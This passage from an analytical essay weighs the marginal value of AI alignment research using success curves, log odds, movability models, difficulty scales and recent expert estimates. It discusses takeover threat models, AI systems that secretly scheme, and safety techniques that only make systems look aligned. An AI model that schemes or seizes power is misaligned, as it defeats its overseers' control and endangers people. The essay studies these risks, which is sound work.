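- $1 million pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total.
- Multiplying this by 1% gives a change in the probability of survival of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

This calculation gives each hour the average effect of all the hours, which is the assumption Budolfson warns against. Tarsney defends it as very conservative because early work should achieve more than later work. That is plausible for a collection of many risks, but with a single distant threshold the first hours could achieve less than the average. Tarsney acknowledges that someone could argue for a lower figure, for example if the world's path is already nearly impossible to change. Most of the other estimates he considers are much higher, up to 10⁻⁷ for the same sum.

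The difference between these figures largely determines whether fanaticism is a problem for the donor. If extinction would kill eight billion people, a 10⁻⁷ chance of preventing it saves 800 lives in expectation. Using GiveWell's estimates, Tarsney calculates that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives. The two options save the same number of lives in expectation if the chance of preventing extinction is about 1 in 24 million. Parfit's voter had a smaller chance than that of making a difference, and few people would call that voter a fanatic.

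At Tarsney's lower bound, the same $1 million saves only 0.00016 present lives in expectation, so the case for spending it depends on future generations. He finds that under some plausible assumptions, most of the expected value could come from scenarios in which humanity survives because of the grant, settles the stars and remains extremely stable, with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. The objection to fanaticism is much stronger in this case.

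Another problem with a cutoff for tiny probabilities is that the result depends on how people divide up the money. Suppose a donor ignores any chance below one in a billion. A $1 million grant that raises the chance of survival by 10⁻⁷ passes the test. If a thousand people each give $1,000 to the same project, each gift raises the chance by about 10⁻¹⁰ and fails, even though the project receives the same total.

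### Rules that many donors follow

This matters most when people turn a judgement about one gift into advice for everyone. Suppose that in the original example 1,000 donors each pay for one unit of alignment research. Each correctly calculates that withdrawing would lower the chance of a safe outcome by only about 0.022 percentage points. If 500 of them adopt the rule that such a small effect isn't worth paying for and withdraw, the chance falls from 50% to 35%. Adding up their estimates gives a loss of 11 points, which is too low because each withdrawal increases the effect of the next.

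The contrast is even greater when there is slack. One extra customer won't make Richard print more T-shirts, but a campaign that brings in 3,001 extra customers in an average month will make him print 5,000 more. If A is around 3,000 and the world is going to do 1,000 units, one more unit is worthless, while 2,000 more would raise the chance of a safe outcome from almost nothing to 50%. So line 4 can be terrible advice to publish even if it is true of each gift.

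Parfit changed his mind about how to explain such cases. In 1984 he thought it was a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". A donor deciding on a single gift can take everyone else's behaviour as given and count only what the gift adds. But a foundation that sets a policy for a hundred grants, or a charity evaluator that advises thousands of readers, is making one choice that affects all of those gifts, and the effect of that choice is the total effect of everyone who follows it.

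A lone donor can't use this reasoning. If nobody will fund the other 2,000 units, the good they would have done is no reason to pay for one. Kagan discusses theories that would provide such a reason, including duties that belong to a group, but he finds it unclear how members inherit these duties or what they should do when a group duty conflicts with an individual one. He also sets aside the influence of one person's choice on others, though he notes that it is often significant and may be decisive. For a donor whose gift would encourage others to give, that influence could be worth more than the research the gift pays for.

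## How the value of an addition depends on the odds of success

Estimates of the chance of a safe outcome range from almost zero to well above 90%. The same additional research can matter a lot if the chance is near the middle of this range but very little if it is near either end, so two people who agree about what the research achieves may still disagree about its value.

The usual picture is an S-shaped *success curve*. Its horizontal axis shows effort, or anything else that helps, and its vertical axis shows the probability of a safe outcome. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the world is so far from success that a little more work hardly helps. It is steep in the middle, and flat again at the top, where success is nearly certain anyway. (It describes one final success or failure, not a hazard that people face every month.) The most common formula for such a curve is the logistic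 function:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. People often count log odds in *bits*, where one extra bit doubles the odds, for example from 1:1 to 2:1. A bit changes the probability by very different amounts depending on where it starts:

| Chance of a safe outcome | With one more bit | With one bit fewer |
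| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2% (+0.1 points) | 0.05% (−0.05 points) |
| 1% | 2.0% (+1.0) | 0.5% (−0.5) |
| 10% | 18.2% (+8.2) | 5.3% (−4.7) |
| 50% | 66.7% (+16.7) | 33.3% (−16.7) |
| 90% | 94.7% (+4.7) | 81.8% (−8.2) |
| 99% | 99.5% (+0.5) | 98.0% (−1.0) |

The last column matters for the harmlessness argument. If a capabilities project lowers the odds of a safe outcome by one bit, the chance of that outcome falls by about 17 percentage points when it starts at 50%, but by only half a point when it starts at 1%. Low odds therefore reduce the harm of capabilities research as well as the benefit of alignment research.

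For small additions, the two effects shrink by the same factor. For larger additions, the effects differ a little because the curve bends. Gaining a bit adds more than losing a bit takes away when the odds are below even, and less when they are above even, but the two always differ by less than a factor of two.

### Counting progress in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed measuring progress on alignment in log odds. He thought humanity's chances of survival were so low that doubling them would only move them "from 0% to 0%", which made it hard to stay motivated. He therefore suggested scoring each project by the bits it adds, and called the score "dignity". A project that doubles a minute chance of survival earns one bit, the same as a project that improves even odds to 2:1. He published the proposal on April Fools' Day 2022,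 but he meant the unit seriously.

Yudkowsky was rounding when he put the odds of success at zero. A colleague at MIRI wrote in the discussion that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real estimate were as low as one in a billion.

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit because it lets people with very different expectations agree about how much a piece of research helps. For example, a breakthrough that both men would consider an incredible success might lower Christiano's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

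| | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk before and after | 20%, then 10% | 99%, then 98% |
| Odds of success before and after | 4:1, then 9:1 | 1:99, then 1:49 |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 1% |
| Gain in the chance of success | 10 points | 1 point |
| Gain in log odds | 1.17 bits | 1.01 bits |

The optimist's gain is fifty times the pessimist's when measured as the share of risk removed and ten times when measured in probability, but only about 16% larger in bits. They disagree mainly about how likely failure was to begin with.

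Christiano also gave a reason to expect this agreement. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the world's research exceeds a threshold T. Research raises the expected quality *m*, and luck spreads the actual quality around *m* in a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. If *s* is the width of that spread, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

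log odds of success = (m − T) / s

One more unit of quality adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the value of T. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore disagree about T and still agree on how much the unit adds.

For a simpler example, suppose someone learns that the first digit of a combination lock is 3. They gain log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of information whether the lock has three dials or ten. With three dials, this raises the chance of opening the lock in one guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With ten, it raises the chance from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, so the guess will still almost certainly fail.

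Christiano's result depends on the shape of the distribution. If luck follows a normal distribution instead, raising expected quality by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.16 to the natural log odds of success when expected quality is at the threshold, and 0.32 when it is three standard deviations short. The pessimist should then credit the same research with twice as much progress in log odds. But it still raises the pessimist's probability of success by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 4 points at the threshold.

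Adding a researcher also differs from adding a unit of quality, because one researcher adds less to a larger field. In the worked example of the race between two thresholds, doubling alignment research from 1,000 units adds 0.9 bits, and doubling it again adds 1.1. If each doubling adds about one bit, one more researcher adds roughly 0.005 bits to a field of 300 people and 0.0005 bits to a field of 3,000.

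### Why bits are only a short-term guide

A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal objected that maximising expected log odds is incoherent. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives either 1% or 0.1%, depending on a coin toss. The second plan gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But the average of its two log odds corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log odds would choose the first.

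Such a person's preference would also depend on when they expected to see the coin. If nobody ever looked at it, the second plan would be a 0.55% chance, and they would prefer it. They could even have a reason to avoid learning how hard alignment is, because the news might be bad, and bad news lowers log odds sharply when the chance is already low.

The reply in the discussion was that log odds are a short-term guide, like a gambler's rule of betting only a fraction of their money. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything the gambler owns and a 49% chance of losing it all has a positive expected return, but a gambler who takes it ten times has only about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left. If more good bets are coming, it makes sense to keep enough money to take them. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely, and who expects many chances to multiply the odds by some factor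 but no chance to raise the probability by a large amount at once, can likewise aim to improve the log odds for now. In the long run they should still maximise the probability of survival.

The commenter was not fully convinced, because people who expect to gain bits in future should already count those gains in their estimate. If someone puts the chance of survival at 0.1% but is confident that ten more one-bit improvements are coming, their estimate should already be about 50%.

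That example also shows why the unit is useful. The first of those ten bits adds only 0.1 percentage points, and the last adds almost 17. Someone who multiplied the first gain by ten would expect the ten projects to add one point in total, but they would actually add about 50.

Counting in bits works well for comparing alignment projects with each other, since they all start from the same odds. But a donor can't use bits alone to decide whether to fund alignment research at all. One bit could raise the probability of success by 17 percentage points or by a billionth of a point, and a donor who is also considering a malaria charity needs to know which. The futility argument is about probability, so measuring in bits does not answer it.

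However, even a 0.1% chance of success doesn't make every addition negligible. On this curve, a small addition changes the probability of success, *p*, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when the chance is 0.1%, so an addition is about 250 times less valuable at the lower odds. The invented $1 million grant from the first section, which saved 8,000 lives in expectation, would still save about 32.

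### When the outcome may already be settled

So far, *p* has been a single number, but someone can put the chance of success at 50% for two different reasons. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaign for a bill in a city council. In one case, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has taken a firm position and most members will follow, but the campaigners don't know what it is. The bill has even odds in both cases, but lobbying looks much more useful in the first, because in the second it probably wouldn't change the result.

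Forethought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether this is a reason to give up on *flourishing*, meaning that humanity achieves a mostly great future if it survives. The model it uses, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato devised, applies equally well to alignment. It starts with an "objective" chance *p*. To picture this, imagine running many copies of the present world with differences too small for anyone to notice, and counting the share that succeed. The chance depends on a baseline B, which reflects the hidden difficulty of the problem, and on extra effort E:

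p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B + αE)))

The number α says how far one unit of effort shifts the log odds. Differentiating with respect to E gives the *movability* of the outcome:

movability = α × p(1 − p)

Nobody knows *p*, so a funder has to average over its possible values. The average of p(1 − p) is the mean of *p* minus the mean of p². Since the mean of p² equals the variance plus the square of the mean:

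expected movability = α × [mean × (1 − mean) − variance]

The variance is the penalty for the possibility that the outcome is already settled. Three people can all say that the chance of a safe outcome is 50% and still get very different results:

| Belief about the objective chance | Variance | Expected movability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that it is 50% | 0 | 0.25 × α |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped distribution | 0.125 | 0.125 × α |
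| 45% on a chance of 1%, 45% on 99%, 10% on 50% | 0.216 | 0.034 × α |

The second belief is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. It puts 59% of the probability on chances between 10% and 90%, so it only halves the movability, even though its curve rises steeply at both ends and makes the outcome look settled.

The third person thinks the outcome is almost certainly settled one way or the other, but effort is still worth about a seventh of what it would be if the chance of success were definitely 50%. Almost three quarters of that value comes from the 10% probability that the outcome is open. For the movability to be 1,000 times lower than it is at 50%, this person would have to rule out the middle and believe the chance is either below about 0.025% or above about 99.975%.

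Forethought's essay describes these penalties as surprisingly small, "even for probability distributions which appear almost totally predetermined". Its best guess about flourishing reduces the movability of flourishing by around 60%, and it calls a factor of two a small change given how uncertain everything else is. The essay predicts a smaller penalty for survival, partly because close calls with nuclear weapons show that survival isn't guaranteed. Those close calls are less helpful as evidence about alignment, because they don't show how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals.

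This is a problem for anyone who infers that extra research is worthless because the outcome is probably settled. Holding Dickens's view that nobody can change a 50% chance of doom requires the same extreme confidence here as in the discussion of slack.

### Does uncertainty help or hurt?

Uncertainty about the alignment threshold made a small addition more valuable in the earlier examples, but Forethought's formula seems to imply the opposite, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. Forethought keeps the average chance of success the same as uncertainty grows, which always lowers the movability. The earlier examples instead kept a person's best guess about the difficulty the same, and doubt about that guess raised the average chance.

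For a pessimist, admitting doubt strengthens the case for research far more than it weakens it. If a pessimist is certain that the chance of a safe outcome is 0.1%, the expected movability is 0.001 × α. If they admit a 10% probability that the chance is really 50%, the expected movability rises to 0.026 × α, which is 26 times as much. Their overall estimate of the chance of a safe outcome also rises, to about 5%. Someone who was certain of that 5% would get 0.048 × α, so Forethought is right that the possibility of a settled outcome lowers expected movability for the same overall estimate.

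Most of the expected value comes from futures whose outcome is still open, so it may seem sensible for researchers to assume that they are in one. *Senses of Alignment By Default* makes a similar recommendation. It distinguishes five positions on how hard alignment is, from the view that intelligent systems will be aligned automatically to the view that only stopping AI development can prevent disaster. It calls the futures in which choices matter most "affectable worlds", and suggests that people concentrate on those where alignment needs special effort but is achievable, even if they think these are less than 50% likely.

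Yudkowsky warned against a careless version of this reasoning. People who make one convenient assumption because "otherwise we're doomed anyway" tend to make another whenever they meet an unpleasant fact. After five assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a future that has a 0.03% chance of happening. He also thought such schemes often do harm and take resources from more realistic work. The formula for expected movability avoids the first mistake because it multiplies the value of effort in each future by the probability of that future. A researcher can reasonably choose work that helps mainly in open futures, as long as they remember how unlikely those futures are.

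### The assumption about α

Forethought assumes that α does not depend on *p*, so one unit of effort shifts the log odds by the same amount in an easy future as in a nearly hopeless one. For alignment, α might instead be smaller or larger in hard futures. It would be smaller if most research in those futures were irrelevant to the real problem. It would be larger if those futures were hard because hardly anyone had tried the right approach, since a little work on that approach would then have an unusually large effect.

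In the example with 45% at each extreme, a smaller α in the nearly hopeless future makes little difference, because that future contributes only an eighth of the expected movability. If α is ten times larger there, the expected movability more than doubles, from 0.034 to 0.074 times the normal α. The expected movability is most sensitive to α in the open future, and it falls by two thirds if α is a tenth of its normal value there.

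The idea of an objective chance has a deeper difficulty. Someone who knew every relevant fact would already know the outcome, so their *p* would always be zero or one, and the formula would seem to give a movability of zero for everything.

Christiano's derivation helps here, because it shows that α is larger when luck matters less. Suppose the threshold T could be anywhere in a range of 100 units of research quality, with equal probability, and the world's expected quality is in the middle of the range. Compare two amounts of luck:

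- If *s* is 10, α is 0.1 and the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.1. One more unit of quality adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success.
- If *s* is 1, almost every possible threshold makes success either nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the average of p(1 − p) falls to 0.01. But α rises to 1, and one more unit of quality still adds 1 percentage point.

With less luck involved, the outcome is more likely to be settled already, but the curve is steeper in the few cases where it is still open. These effects cancel out, leaving the probability that the threshold is near the world's current course, which is 1 in 100 per unit. This is the density f(RC) from the toy model of two thresholds, calculated in a different way.

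So a U-shaped belief about *p* lowers the value of research only if it comes from a wide range of possible difficulties, or from a gap in the middle of the range. If the range in this example were 1,000 units wide instead of 100, with *s* still at 10, one more unit of quality would add only 0.1 points. Believing that the world is deterministic doesn't by itself lower the value.

Forethought also separates movability from *tractability*, which effective altruists usually define as the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining risk, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%. If both take the same percentage increase in effort, the two problems are equally tractable, though the second raises the chance of success by ten times as many percentage points. Someone who calls alignment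 intractable could mean that research hardly shifts the odds, or that it shifts them where the curve is flat, so the probability of success barely changes. The first claim is about α and the second is about *p*, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

### Where the world is on the curve

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the world in the steep part of the curve. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, and they could then help with the rest. Ordinary precautions, such as training some AI systems to find fault with others, might also work much better than anyone can show in advance. He compared imperfect safety measures to a bed net with holes, which can still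 prevent malaria.

A chance of exactly 10% would make the outcome 36% as movable as it would be at even odds. But Karnofsky also wrote that humanity could be doomed even if its efforts went as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if they went about as badly as possible. Those futures are settled, and they count toward the variance. His conclusion that every bit of work helps still holds in Forethought's model, but how much it helps depends on how much probability he puts on futures between these extremes, and he didn't give a figure.

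Yudkowsky's view implies a different curve, with a long flat stretch followed by a nearly vertical one. In a list of reasons to expect disaster, also from 2022, he wrote that practically all of the difficulty is in getting an AI that is less than certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed this could probably reduce the risk to below 5% "with only slightly more effort". Going from a 90% risk to a 5% risk is a gain of 7.4 bits. On his view, α is therefore much larger near the steep part of the curve than it is today.

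If he is right, a gain and a loss of the same size can have very different effects. At the foot of the cliff, an addition could be enormously valuable, while an equal setback would do little harm. At the top, an addition would help little, while a setback could do enormous harm. Far out on the flat stretch, neither would change the outcome unless many others followed. The flat stretch is the strongest support the success curve gives to the futility argument, and that support depends more on the shape of the curve than on the low odds themselves.

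AI companies have tended to avoid committing to one position. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three groups of scenarios:

- In *optimistic* scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and catastrophic failures of alignment are very unlikely.
- In *intermediate* scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
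- In *pessimistic* scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

Anthropic expects safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios, as the success curve implies. In pessimistic ones, it hopes that failed attempts will provide evidence that persuades the world to stop building advanced AI, so the research could still be worth funding to learn how hard the problem is. Anthropic also sells advanced AI, and this plan involves building it. One critic pointed out that work that makes sense in an optimistic scenario can be dangerous in a pessimistic one. Rapidly building larger models is the obvious example. A company that prepares for every scenario may therefore be making some of them worse.

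Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a diagram of the same range with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the Moon landing programme), P vs. NP and impossible. P vs. NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* replaces the labels with the techniques that would be sufficient. At level 2, RLHF is enough. Level 4 needs methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge alone, level 6 adds tools for inspecting what happens inside a system, and level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the basis of all current frontier AI. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the paper placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3.

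Olah advised working on whatever lies just past the current frontier of safety research, because each advance covers a few more possible difficulties. An advance from level 3 to level 4 changes the outcome only if the true difficulty is in that gap. The chance of this is again the probability that the threshold is close to what the world will achieve. *Ten Levels* adds that an insufficient technique can still make a system look aligned, which hides the problem and helps to sell the product. If alignment is hard, the same addition could therefore have a negative α.

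In early 2026, one attempt to put numbers on Olah's labels used rough estimates from language models. Steam engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took more than 3 million. Alignment and safety research had used somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000, and the person who made the comparison guessed that the field was 10% to 20% done. These figures are very uncertain, but they show that the scale doesn't only measure the amount of work. P vs. NP is further along it than steam engine safety, even though it has taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, because it seems to need a new idea and nobody knows how to get one by hiring more people.

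### Recent assessments

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. He thinks current models are mostly well aligned, and that if alignment only means removing bad behaviour that developers can easily detect, it is at most as hard as building the steam engine. But he says the reasons to expect serious difficulty haven't come up yet. People can still read and understand what models do, and developers have done little training on long tasks that reward gathering money and influence. In early 2024, he gave this kind of training a 20% to 25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, and it still worries him most. He clearly lowered his estimate for only one of his three concerns, that learning to predict text would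 by itself produce a misaligned system, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) disputes his confidence about the easier cases. It argues that humanity would probably still die at that level of difficulty unless governments and AI developers took extinction risk more seriously. The odds of success depend not only on how hard the problem is, but also on whether anyone makes the effort and uses the results.

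The odds of success also affect which additions are valuable. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of finding a solution, but developers have only a 10% chance of applying it properly. If these are independent, the chance of a safe outcome is 9%. The same amount of effort would raise either chance by 0.09 × α. But a better chance of finding a solution helps only in the 10% of cases where developers would apply it properly, while a better chance of proper use helps in the 90% of cases where there is a solution. Effort spent on developers' behaviour is therefore worth nine times as much as effort spent on finding a solution. A low overall chance of success can come from a part of the problem that alignment research doesn't address.

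Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reported in January that simple changes to training had been very effective. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Scores on these audits improved a lot between May and November 2025, and one type of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero. Leike wrote that he had never been so optimistic, although he agreed with Hubinger that this was alignment "on easy mode".

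They differ mainly on how much people have to solve themselves. Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and at least as trustworthy, which can then work out how to align more powerful systems. In terms of the threshold, this makes A much smaller. Hubinger supports the same plan, but he thinks building a trustworthy AI researcher might already require solving some of the hard problems, and that there may not be time to leave them until the end.

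Good behaviour by current models is weak evidence on this question. As Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose someone thinks an easy future and a hard one are equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing well-behaved models at 100% in the easy future and 80% in the hard one. Seeing well-behaved models should then raise their confidence in the easy future from 50% to only 56%.

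Some specialists have changed their estimates much more. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds of avoiding extinction improve by about 3.6 bits. A further small improvement in the odds would change the probability of extinction only about a quarter as much as before, so by his estimate additional alignment research is now less valuable because extinction is already less likely.

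Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his job in AI safety in December 2025. He thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. This is the futility argument applied to near-certain success instead of near-certain failure. But even at a 5% risk of failure, a little more research would change the chance of success about a fifth as much as it would at even odds. Someone who sees no point in the work would have to think that the risk is far smaller than 5%, or that the work no longer affects it.

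Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that methods for supervising stronger systems have worked better than he expected, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He has written that the risk of extinction from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and major investment in safety, and that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". If so, α is large, at least for an effort on that scale. But he is describing a world that tries much harder, so we can't tell from his claim how much of the benefit would come from each small step.

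## Whether alignment research adds up in small steps

The two-threshold toy model assumed *additivity*, meaning that separate pieces of alignment research add up to one total. The futility argument assumes it too, because it starts from the idea that safety depends on having enough research. If the assumption is wrong, headcounts and budgets are a poor guide to progress. A hundred small contributions might then be worth much more than a hundred times one of them, be worth nothing, or do harm.

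### Research that more people cannot shorten

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a simple counterexample to additivity in 2022. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years are *parallel* work, which people can divide into five-year pieces and do at the same time. 180 people could finish it in five years. More realistically, Soares suggests 1,800 people over ten years, of whom one in ten does the job correctly half the time.
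- The other 100 person-years are *serial* work. They form four strands of 25 years each, and extra people cannot shorten a strand because every step depends on the one before.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves just enough time for the 25 years of serial work if people start soon. A project that completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought AGI two years closer would guarantee failure, because the serial work could not be finished in 24 years. The additive rule would still strongly favor the project, since it supplies 90% of the research that safety requires and shortens the remaining time by less than a tenth.

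In this example, adding people beyond the first 40 doesn't shorten the work. Four competent people can each take one serial strand while 36 others finish the parallel work in 25 years, and a field of 4,000 would also need 25 years. But if nobody is working on the fourth strand, one person who starts on it can make success possible, which a thousand more people doing parallel work could not do.

Soares expects time to be the scarce resource, though he says his real picture is more complicated. He thinks observing the behaviour of AI systems is fairly parallel, because many people can do it at once, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much more serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rethinking the basic ideas, and he notes that fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs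 three rounds of replacing its concepts, five years won't be enough, however many people join when AGI is close.

He therefore rejects the argument that a project is good because it advances alignment twice as much as capabilities. He thinks people who say this are usually giving up serial time to get parallel work done. He is more favourable to theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, because more of its benefit to alignment is serial.

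How much a lost year matters depends on how likely the serial work is to finish in time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 30 years from now, so serial work that takes 25 years has a 20% chance of finishing first. If the parallel work has an independent 80% chance of being done in time, the chance of a safe outcome is 16%. A project that raises the 80% to 90% but delays the serial work by three months increases the overall chance to 17.1%. If the delay is a year, the overall chance falls to 14.4%. But if AGI is 10 to 50 years away, the same project helps even with a year's delay, raising the overall chance from 50% to 54%. So Soares is right that a good ratio isn't enough, but his example makes lost time look more decisive than it is when nobody knows the deadline.

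### Results that have to fit

In 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that when a field has a big unsolved problem at its centre, a result about a smaller problem is useful only if it fits whatever eventually solves the big one. A railway company could build excellent track up to a river before its engineers know where a bridge can cross. If the only good site turns out to be thirty miles upstream, the company has made no progress. Similarly, a method for detecting bad intentions in current language models might be useless if dangerous AI works on different principles.

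A commenter replied that many fields don't have such a centre. In capabilities research, people can separately improve the training data, the architecture of the model, the optimiser that adjusts it, the code and the hardware. These improvements are mostly independent, and their effects roughly multiply. If each one makes training 2% more efficient, 35 of them double its efficiency, and no researcher needs to know what the others are doing. The commenter gave medicine, education and computer chess as other examples.

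Wentworth answered that someone has already solved the central problem in these fields. Deep learning works, so what remains is many small improvements to it. The commenter partly accepted this but pointed out that many people didn't notice when deep learning solved the problem, and some may still not have. Alignment researchers might therefore already have an adequate approach without knowing it, and making small improvements to the current one could be a reasonable bet.

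A mechanical engineer in the same discussion gave examples that support both sides. The hard part of developing a surgical robot is usually finding out what surgeons need, and if the team gets that wrong, good design won't fix it. Robotics as a whole has advanced through many small improvements, but in any five-year period one or two large bottlenecks tend to hold it back. The engineer said these used to be gearboxes, then processor speed and motor power, and are now batteries and machine vision. Once a bottleneck is solved, further work on that part consists of small refinements.

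Wentworth's argument is best read as a reason to discount small results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone solves the central problem in time, and a 10% chance that a given result fits the solution. The result is then worth 2% of what it would be worth if both were certain. That is a large discount, but a valuable contribution would still be worth something. The discount also applies to other people's research. If only a tenth of all alignment research will fit, the paper's ratio and the world's ratio in the publication rule shrink by the same factor. The more possible solutions the paper is compatible with, relative to the average paper, the more easily it passes.

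Small contributions can also overlap. One researcher guessed that a very large amount of well-executed but fairly ordinary machine learning research, done at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic thought this was too optimistic because the techniques would tend to work or fail together. Suppose there are three techniques, each with a 50% chance of working, and only one needs to work. The chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they work or fail together because they rely on the same assumption, which is no better than having one technique.

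### Whether an AI can be 20% aligned

For small steps to add up, partial progress must also be able to make AI partly safe. In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) argues that any AI able to solve alignment could also notice that its goals differ from ours and wonder why it should help. In a follow-up essay three days later, Rogero doubted that "20% aligned" has any coherent meaning on which reaching 30% would make it safe to build a much more powerful system.

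His reason is that any AI with goals incompatible with ours could get more of what it wants by seizing power. How incompatible its goals are affects what it does with that power, but not whether it has a motive to seize it. Whether it succeeds depends on how capable it is. On this view, a weak AI that behaves well is safe only because it is weak. Rogero allows for a few exceptions, such as an AI that is extremely close to aligned, or one that has narrow abilities and is *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it. He thinks current methods are far from producing either.

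Greenblatt uses a weaker standard, which he explained in the comments on Rogero's first essay. He needs an AI that reliably pursues its developers' aims while it does safety research, even on tasks that are hard to check, and that doesn't turn against them when it understands its own motives better. It doesn't have to share all human values. He thinks developers have a reasonable chance of getting such an AI by default, and that extra effort would substantially improve the chance.

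The two positions can be compatible, because even if every AI is either aligned or not, research can gradually change the probability that developers end up with an aligned one. Greenblatt estimated about a 40% chance that, by default, the first AI able to take over all safety work would secretly be scheming, and guessed that well-directed safety work could divide that chance by three.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. By this definition, progress can also be gradual, because a field can advance by making one more level safe even if it can't yet handle the next. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from the lower levels will carry over. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that many critical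 differences are unavoidable between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first dangerously powerful ones. They also guess that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they say their case doesn't depend on this.

Rogero was answering a hypothetical in which Greenblatt tried to work out whether alignment could keep up. An AI company puts 5% of its resources into reducing the risk of takeover and most of the rest into capabilities. Greenblatt asks first whether the company can align an AI capable enough to take over all safety work. If it can, he asks whether such AIs could keep their successors safe while capabilities research continues. For the second question he makes what he calls a "really stupid guess":

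- Safety needs the equivalent of 20 serial years of work by more than 100,000 of these AIs in parallel.
- They must finish before capabilities rise by three standard deviations above their own level, measured on the range of human experts.
- If they finish in time, they have a method that will keep working for more powerful systems. If not, AI takes over.

If the AIs think 40 times as fast as people, 20 serial years take six months. Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that capabilities would rise by three standard deviations within six months, which would mean failure. But the AIs doing the safety work would improve too. He guessed that they would work three times as fast after the first standard deviation and ten times as fast after the second. With those gains, he estimated that a little under three weeks might be enough, and put the chance of success at this stage at maybe 80%. That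 estimate of the time needed assumes that their speed rises smoothly. If it rises only when the AIs reach each new level, the same figures give almost six weeks.

Rogero was about 70% confident that any amount of thinking sufficient to solve alignment would also be sufficient to defeat humanity, no matter how many AI copies shared it or how many years they took. He expected people to have done about 0.1% of the work of aligning superintelligence by the time such AIs arrive, rather than 95%. Even if gradual progress is possible, he saw no reason to expect a company that spends 95% of its effort on capabilities to solve alignment first.

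The first objection applies only if the AIs are misaligned, and Greenblatt's second question assumes that they aren't. So the disagreement is mostly about the first question, where Greenblatt was less confident. He put the chance of catastrophe at that stage at about 25% if the company directed its safety work well and 70% if it directed the work as he expected, although he later thought part of the second figure was too pessimistic. The company spends the same 5% in both cases. If he is even roughly right, the choice of what to work on next matters more than the amount of work.

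The objection about spending is stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself. With 5% of the spending against 95% for capabilities, alignment can keep up if each step in capabilities takes at least 19 times as much work as making that step safe. Rogero thinks alignment is at least as hard as capabilities, and probably much harder. Greenblatt suspects that many later gains in capabilities will take enormous amounts of work, but neither has measured how much work alignment or capabilities takes.

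### When partial safety encourages deployment

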